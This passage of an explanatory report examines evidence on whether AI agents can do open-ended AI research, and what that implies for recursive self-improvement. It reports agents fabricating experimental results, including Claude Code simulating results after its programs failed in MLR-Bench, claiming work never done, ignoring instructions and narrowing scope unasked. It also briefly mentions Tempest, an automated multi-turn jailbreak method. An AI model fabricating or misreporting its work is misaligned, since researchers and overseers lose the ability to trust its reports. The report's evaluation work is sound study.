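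Reports from inside OpenAI support this. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long. The researchers are judging their own abilities, so their opinions are weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

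### From one GPU to a large laboratory

The 2.30 may not apply to work at a large AI company, even as a measure of experimental skill. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to score, with little noise and a scoring time typically under ten minutes. Each task needs only one GPU, while an experiment in a large laboratory may occupy thousands, and researchers there have to predict from small runs what will happen in a large one. None of the tasks requires the Researcher to coordinate with others during the work.

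Other features of the test may understate what models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best scaffold, and a company could spend 30 times as much on each run before the run cost as much as an expert. The benchmark also allows only one experiment at a time, while companies run many in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing faster. Testing this would require giving human experts many more GPUs, which would make the baseline much more expensive.

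## Taking an open question to a finished paper

A TasteVal run ends after 40 GPU-hours, and a score measures how good the result is. A researcher who takes an open question to a finished paper has no such score. The work can take weeks or months, and the researcher has to stay focused on the question while code breaks and experiments fail.

For example, one of the questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to AI agents asks for an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patients' records. TabPFN's accuracy can fall when new data differs from the examples it received, and people may not notice because the correct answers often arrive much later. The alarm has to go off when accuracy has fallen but stay silent when the data has changed harmlessly, for instance because a hospital has switched units of measurement. It also has to exploit something specific to this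 kind of model.

A researcher might begin with several signals inside the model that could reveal the problem. Suppose one of them works, but a small experiment has only a 40% chance of showing it. A researcher who drops every signal after one failed test will discard the working one 60% of the time. If all the signals fail, the researcher can run stronger tests, look for new signals, or report that the approach doesn't work. A general negative claim needs far more evidence than a few failures, because somebody else may find a signal that works. A positive result needs checking too, and the researcher has to decide when there is enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader.

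### Papers that passed peer review

One way to test whether an AI system can take an open question to a finished paper is to send its papers to reviewers who don't know which submissions a machine wrote. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* with The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. The system proposes ideas and discards those that closely resemble existing papers. It then writes code and tries many versions of an experiment in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Finally, it writes the paper and reviews it.

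The team submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Workshops are smaller meetings with a lower bar than the main conference, and this one focused on methods that had unexpectedly failed. Two of the manuscripts fell short of acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

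The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and 2.1 would be accepted on average. One acceptance in three therefore doesn't suggest that the system writes papers as good as a typical workshop submission, but it is also only weak evidence that they are worse, since three average papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

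People also chose what to submit. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the preprint on the experiment, the system generated about 40 ideas and the team picked three. The system then ran each idea several times with different seeds, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, results or text. Lu and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would still have written the same papers, along with others and at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. The team wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it does.

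In the successful manuscript, the system tested a penalty meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways, but it did not help on artificial arithmetic problems. When the team inspected the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handles new problems. The workshop reviewers complained mainly about other things, such as the weak justification for the penalty and the use of only one type of network. The team concluded that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

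Zochi, a system from Intology, passed a harder test when the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted its paper on Tempest. Tempest is an automated method for getting a language model to break its safety rules over several turns of conversation. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about 20%, according to its proceedings.

Intology said in its announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper*, that humans were involved only in preparing the manuscript, typically with figures, citation formatting and minor fixes. Kirgis and colleagues also list human involvement in internal review and in the rebuttal, the written reply to reviewers. Human help with the rebuttal could matter because a good reply can change reviewers' minds.

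### Why one acceptance is weak evidence

The NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, roughly the rate NeurIPS found, then the second committee rejects about 12 of the 25 papers the first accepts. Committees that each chose 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37, so reviewers do better than chance, but a single decision is still noisy.

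This noise helps anyone who submits many papers. If a developer submits ten, each with an independent 20% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the developer then announces only the successes, readers can't distinguish the developer's system from one whose papers are always accepted.

A much weaker system can also get a paper accepted if it submits enough of them. With a 5% chance per paper, 45 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one acceptance. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) puts the model fees for the first version of The AI Scientist at about $15 per paper, so 45 papers would cost about $675. Lu and colleagues reported their two failures, but an announcement that mentions only an acceptance leaves out the number of attempts.

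Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found made-up references in more than 100 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, another large conference on language processing.

### AI reviewers and made-up results

An AI reviewer can read thousands of papers, but it may be too lenient. Lu and colleagues compared their AI reviewer with the committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Both scored 66%, but they made opposite errors. The human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers the other committee had rejected, while the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers ICLR had rejected in 2025. Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to conclude that the system's papers are approaching workshop standard, so that conclusion may be too generous.

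AI reviewers can rate AI-written papers much higher than human reviewers do. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI reviewers gave generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

A reviewer who reads only the paper may also fail to notice that the experiments never took place. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 topics from machine-learning workshops and had models turn them into ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the experiments for ten topics and, for eight of them, reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. In one case, its logs showed that the program had failed to run and the agent had generated simulated results instead. It made up results even when instructed not to.

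Two AI judges gave the three models that completed the whole process about 8 out of 10 for their ideas, but the models' finished papers averaged between 3.75 and 4.70. The scoring criteria differed, so the size of the drop isn't exact, but it resembles the result of the execution study by Si and colleagues, in which AI ideas lost their early advantage once researchers had carried them out. Because the judges could also read the code, they detected more made-up results than the human reviewers did. Some reviewers still noticed such results, for example when random guessing scored 65% on a task where it should have scored about 50%.

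Gaddipati and colleagues tested six research systems on eight outstanding papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They summarised each paper's hypotheses, experiments and findings and converted the summary into each system's input format, so the task was closer to reproduction than to invention. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing. The other 45 produced manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review and 10 of the remaining 37 were accepted in an automated conference review.

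Three people then reviewed each of the 10 accepted papers, knowing that AI had written them. Reviewers reported made-up or unsupported claims in 59% of these reviews. The correlation between their overall scores and those from the automated review was only 0.29, and 10 papers are too few to reliably distinguish that from zero.

One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, only writes text, so any experimental results in its papers cannot have come from experiments it ran. Human reviewers rated its papers among the 10 slightly better than the other systems' papers, and only 33% of their reviews of its papers reported made-up or unsupported claims. Some of its papers may have contained little to make up, because two of the eight source papers were position papers, which argue for a view and need few experiments. Still, the result suggests that experts can't reliably recognise invented results from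 the text alone. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, so these failure rates don't describe current models.

### Having the original authors grade the work

Shadow evaluations address several of these weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, and gave each to an agent. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The team reported every main run, so readers know how many attempts there were.

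The TabPFN question came from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The other came from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. This second question was about personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour in language models, such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights.

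Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 of model credits, money for GPUs, a Linux machine and full internet access. They could delegate work to subagents, or further instances of the model. One subagent reviewed the finished paper, seeing only the paper and a NeurIPS review form, and three outside AI services could also review drafts. The authors set the questions without suggesting an approach.

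The agents had five days at first. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had marked "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research itself.

The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and preparing the final documents. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Eleven collaborators had predicted what problems the agents would have, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

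The authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The Personas agent chose five traits, such as formal and verbose, without a clear reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model could score well just by picking up vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, found one result interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one area can make it behave badly in others, but in the agent's experiments, training only on the style of such answers did not.

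The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals, but Nguyen thought it was essentially an existing method. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

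### Five ways the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why two competent engineers had produced such weak papers.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, then dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents relied on small datasets that were artificial or chosen by hand. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

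The agents responded to criticism unimaginatively. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent that reviewed the papers never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the authors later raised. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed signals did not show that no signal would work. The TabPFN agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of looking for a better signal or a stronger test. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

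Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it settled on a paper about why the alarm couldn't be built. It could have given the question to a new subagent without the history of failures, but the agents rarely did this. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had no answer.

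Both agents left most of their money unspent. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although they could check their budgets at any time and were told to use what remained. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Agents in RECLAIM often stopped early too. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents plan as if they worked at human speed and underestimate how much they can do in a few hours.

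The agents also gradually stopped following instructions. The team told them to spend 48 hours exploring before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged these rules early on but later ignored them. Only one used its paid credit for the best outside reviewer, and both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. A likely cause is that the scaffold shortens the record of earlier work when it grows too long, and instructions can get lost.

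The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The failures in these papers therefore differed from those in MLR-Bench, where the main problem was that the reported experiments had not happened.

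### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

A poor scaffold could have caused some of these failures. OpenClaw restarted the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times because of the software fault, and each time the agent lost part of its memory of the project. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, with the same time and money. If the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a fresh review of its draft.

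This agent spent too fast instead of too slowly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of the allotted time left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, which left little for a larger test of the best one and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. As in the first run, the agent reported a negative result without a new contribution.

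It did improve on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using a dataset in which the change had occurred in the real world. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the paper's authors for this run, so the comparison relies on the team's reading of the logs and the draft. The comparison makes a fault specific to OpenClaw an unlikely explanation, but a scaffold designed for long research projects might still do better.

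### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. An agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The logs are stronger evidence than the two rejections, because the same mistakes occurred in both projects and in the repeat.

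The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests that his own approach influenced his judgment. Stephan Rabanser, an author of the original TabPFN paper, was also on the team that ran the study. But several of the main objections don't depend on preferring another approach. For example, a few failed signals don't prove that no signal can work. The AI reviewers made similar criticisms, but the study had no good papers to test them on, so they might have rejected those too.

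The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions and used far more GPU time than the agents did. Given six days, a capable researcher new to the subject might also have written a paper that the original authors rejected. The agents' unspent budgets suggest that a lack of money or computing power was not the main problem, but they don't show how a person would have done.

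In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could have influenced their work. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their first conclusions. The team released reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation, but held back some material from the project that was still unpublished. Kapoor and Narayanan also want to include critics in the core team of future evaluations.

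A reader commented on the essay that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting and lost instructions, may come more from the scaffold than from the model, in which case better software could fix them quickly. After its pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't solve the main problems. Planned follow-up experiments will use more papers and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

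### Newer agents on fifteen open questions

The Carnegie Mellon test of nine AI systems on open scientific problems covered newer models and more questions. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, to suggest projects that followed up their own papers and that nobody was known to have published. The 15 projects cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. About half have no single score to improve. In one of these, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before it fails.

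Each scientist set the direction and listed what a successful paper would have to establish. The agents saw these conditions in advance, so they had more guidance than the agents in the shadow evaluations. They also had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped before it judged its work complete, a program relaunched it, up to five times.

Each of the nine agents wrote one paper per project, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An AI judge failed 114 of them on integrity, for problems such as claims about work the agent had never done or differences between the paper and the code. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including the one with Opus 4.8, never passed.

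This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Opus 4.8 reported its results honestly, but the standards were different. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while a paper in the newer test failed if it broke any rule on a list, so a careless mismatch between text and code could be enough. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had explicit instructions to check its subagents' work.

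The findings on other weaknesses agree more closely. Lee and colleagues found that agents judged their own work too leniently, seldom went back far enough when an approach failed, and reduced the scope of the project without being asked. With no time limit, the agents spent an average of about 14 hours on each paper.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, and the two OpenAI models had the best integrity results. Some of their lead could come from the judge favouring work like its own. That preference can't explain why the judge failed all 15 of GPT-6 Astra's papers on at least one condition, but the judge being too strict could.

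## Whether faster AI progress needs invention

AI companies need methods that produce better models from the same computing power, not agents that write good papers. Agents can already help by tuning training programs, so how much they can speed up AI progress depends partly on how much of that progress comes from tuning rather than invention.

### What might limit progress

If agents take over the engineering, human judgement may become the limit on AI progress. People would still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and more coding can't make up for a badly chosen question. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. He found more deaths in low-lying districts, which were closer to the contaminated Thames, but he blamed bad air. A program trained on Farr's records might have predicted the deaths more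 accurately than he did, but it would not have found the cause, because the records were organised around air quality.

The opposing argument is that testing many changes can replace insight. An agent needn't know which of a thousand changes will help if it can test them all, and a hundred improvements of 1% each would compound to a factor of 2.7. Karpathy, whose agent found adjustments to his training program that he had missed, thinks researchers at the major laboratories trust their intuition too much, according to The Decoder. The search could also grow much larger. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

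Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one such search, in which two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. They could change only the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the model's weights), the starting weights and some related settings. The better agent cut the number of training steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. The company used idle GPUs, but at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, an older chip, the search would have cost about $35,000. That would be a good bargain only if the 2% carries over to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

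Perhaps neither human judgement nor brute search will matter much for long, because models are acquiring judgement of their own. The best models already match or beat experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal. If that skill keeps improving and extends to choosing problems, human judgement would limit progress only temporarily.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on engineering and 20 on judgement. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28. The speed-up is

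1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would still need 20 days:

| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1 |
| Engineering ten times faster | 28 days | 3.6 |
| Engineering instantaneous | 20 days | 5 |
| Engineering ten times faster, judgement twice as fast | 18 days | 5.6 |
| Everything ten times faster | 10 days | 10 |

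Once engineering is ten times faster, doubling the speed of judgement helps more than eliminating the remaining engineering time.

The limit of 5 applies only if agents can do no more than 80% of the work. If they could do 95%, the limit would be 20. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three main determinants of how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. The calculation also assumes that the work can't be reorganised, but a company could move its freed engineers to the remaining decisions, or settle some of those decisions by experiment instead of argument.

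A 3.6-fold speed-up in research would speed up AI progress as a whole by less, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that a given level of performance needs a third as much computing as a year earlier. The computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency gains came 3.6 times faster and computing power grew as before, the combined growth would be only about twice as fast.

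### When experiments are the limit

The 80/20 calculation treats people's time as the scarce resource. Suppose a company's engineers can prepare 50 experiments a week and its GPUs can run 100. Agents that prepare experiments ten times faster would produce 500 a week, but the GPUs could still run only 100. The company would run twice as many experiments as before, and further improvements in coding would add nothing unless they reduced the GPU time each experiment needs.

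If a shortage of GPUs means that only 100 of 500 experiments can be run, somebody has to choose which 100, so judgement becomes more valuable. The shortage hurts brute search most, because brute search relies on running many experiments that fail.

How much good judgement can reduce the number of tests needed depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft essay, compares possible ideas to points in a landscape, where height represents how well an idea works. If the heights are random, testing one idea gives no information about its neighbours, so AI cannot help and the speed of progress depends on the number of tests. If the landscape has some structure, a good researcher can infer where to look next. Models have learned to predict some of the results of TasteVal's experiments, so at least those landscapes are not entirely random.

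Computing power seems scarce at the large laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimate doesn't show whether better researchers could have managed with less computing. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

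Companies can also buy more GPUs. Davidson and colleagues include this in their model, where higher economic output pays for further research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to a singularity, or explosive growth, within six years. In practice, data centres take time to build and may meet local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

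### Shallow and deep improvements

Even with unlimited GPUs, a search for improvements can run out of things to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. People can reach all of them, but more slowly.

The NanoGPT speedrun includes both shallow and deep improvements. One shallow improvement lowered a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15. A deep one was Muon, a new optimizer that came out of original research and cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models. Among the improvements that agents contributed, one replaced slow loops with library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two GPU operations, for a gain of about 0.9%.

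In the model, the share of apples left on the tree is

remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach, and h and a measure how much searching people and agents have done. Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and people have already picked half of those at every height. Of the original apples, 30% remain within reach of the agents and 20% above it. The agents pick the 30% and then stop. Running them again would find nothing, whereas people could go on to pick the other 20%.

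This explains why agents led at first in RE-Bench and people later overtook them. It also implies that a better agent brings a one-time jump, after which people reduce what remains at the same proportional rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's search in early 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work, but two such searches would not be worth twice as much.

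AI research differs from other kinds of optimisation because its results can improve the agents doing the research. In the apple-tree model, each result makes the next generation of agents slightly more capable. Progress becomes self-sustaining if there are enough results just beyond the agents' current ability, because each generation then improves more than the last. If there are no results at that level of difficulty, progress stalls until people supply them or find another way to improve the agents.

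Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can create new work for agents, which the model leaves out. Muon, for example, came with settings that somebody had to tune. New AI models also arrive so often that a series of jumps might look like steady progress.

A shallow improvement can also bring a larger speed-up than a deep one. Adding two known techniques to the speedrun program brought a 32% speed-up, and adopting a newly released library brought 30%. Muon cut training time by 21%, a speed-up of about 26%. The first two improvements were shallow for the people who made them, but somebody else had to develop the techniques and the library first. A company can therefore make rapid progress without inventing much, as long as others keep inventing.

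### Where past efficiency gains came from

Past AI progress offers a test of whether many small refinements can achieve as much as a few inventions. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, not counting improvements in hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain. They trained small models, removed the period's innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same performance.

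Most of the innovations each reduced the computing needed by less than half, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of model, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Adding up small improvements, as in the example of a hundred gains of 1%, can therefore greatly exaggerate their combined effect.

Two changes mattered much more at larger scales. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process the words of a passage together during training. The other was a better rule for dividing the computing budget between model size and training data. Researchers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, until a 2022 study known as Chinchilla showed that the two should grow in equal proportion.

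Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times by 2023. The factors are roughly:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |

The last figure is the total divided by the other two. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains. On that measure, the first two changes make up 88% of the total.

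This favours the view that progress depends on a few large advances, but the two advances were of different kinds. The Transformer was a new architecture, though it relied on attention, which researchers had already used in LSTMs. Chinchilla came from careful experiments on how performance changes with size, and it added no new component to the model. That work is closer to the skill that TasteVal measures than to invention.

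The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs also grew with computing power. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The estimated advantage was 77 times at the scale of 2017 and continued to grow after that. Some progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from giving one old idea more computing power. If companies stopped increasing their training budgets, that source of progress would stop. An agent that ran only small experiments might also underrate the next such idea, because most of its benefit would appear at large scale.

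The evidence has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. They also account for only 3,360 of the estimated 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might explain much of the rest, but the study leaves these out because the estimates were too uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, patient refinement may have contributed more than the 88% suggests, since agents can filter and test data without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues also studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and their analysis ends in 2023, so it provides little evidence about more recent gains from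 reinforcement learning.

### New results in mathematics

Models have already helped produce new results in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the Erdős problems, a large set of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Tao counts about fifty that people have solved with AI assistance and about six hundred that remain open. He says AI has been very good at searching the long list and "knocking off the easiest of the problems", which fits the view that agents make the easier discoveries.

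Tao also finds the tools bad at partial progress, because they either solve a problem or fail, and leave little for others to build on. He thought the next big advance in the models might solve a few more problems. Cunningham and Shetty published his remarks in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

The solution to an open problem can be new even if the problem was fairly easy, so these cases weaken the argument that models can only rearrange what they have read. They don't show that models can invent without help, since people worked on the solutions too. Nor do they show that models can do the same in machine learning, where no proof can establish that a training method will work better in a large model. Researchers have to train the model to find out, and each test can cost far more than checking a proof.

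### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, treats research taste as a skill that grows as AI systems improve. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, so a company's average taste rises slowly at first and then faster. More research makes software more efficient, which leads to more capable systems with better taste, but further improvements become harder to find.

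Whether progress accelerates depends on which of these effects is stronger. If training budgets and the number of experiments stay fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

S^(m − β)

Here β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and m is the number of times taste doubles whenever efficiency doubles. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. With m at 1.2, the available effort grows by a factor of 2.3 during one doubling, so the next takes 87% as long. With m at 0.8, the next takes 115% as long.

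In a taste-only singularity, each doubling is faster than the last because of improvements in taste alone. With the invented figure of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first, which is why the model's developers call it a singularity. In reality, some physical limit would end the process sooner.

Nobody had directly measured how fast taste improves, so the developers had to estimate it. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) states that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of these guesses with their own result. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points of ECI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers,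 chose values that imply a doubling about every 8 points.

They then ran 10,000 simulations:

| | Kokotajlo's values | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The change moves the median date, by which half of the simulations have reached superintelligence, from mid-2030 to late 2028.

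Jaffe and Sherburn warn that these are "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the recent trend will continue, that it applies to large laboratories as well as to tasks on one GPU, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The last assumption is especially doubtful given the agents' poor choices in open research. The 95% interval for the doubling, 3.1 to 8.8 points, also includes Kokotajlo's 8, so the new measurement doesn't rule out the old guess, though it shows how much the forecast depends on that guess.

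### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could undergo "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it speeds up without growth in human labour or training budgets. For this to happen, better models would have to increase research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that efficiency and research effort have historically grown at the same rate. To keep pace, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15% (1/0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

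To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were close to zero, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is at most about 9% per point, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

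An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity grew by only a fifth over the first eight points, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 16%, which is close to the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, and research effort still triples, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the threshold would be about 18%. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

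An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two steps with equal costs, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they made that step free, training would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. Agents might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, without improving as much at other work.

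They left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn tried adding it to the calculation. According to TasteVal's trend, each additional ECI point makes experimental computing about 15% more effective. If AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

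Laboratories have probably been well above that 30%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about a third of model development costs went to researchers' salaries, and experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. With that mix of spending, better taste alone would not be enough. AI systems would first have to take over much more of the work that companies pay researchers to do.

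## Checking a claim that AI does AI research

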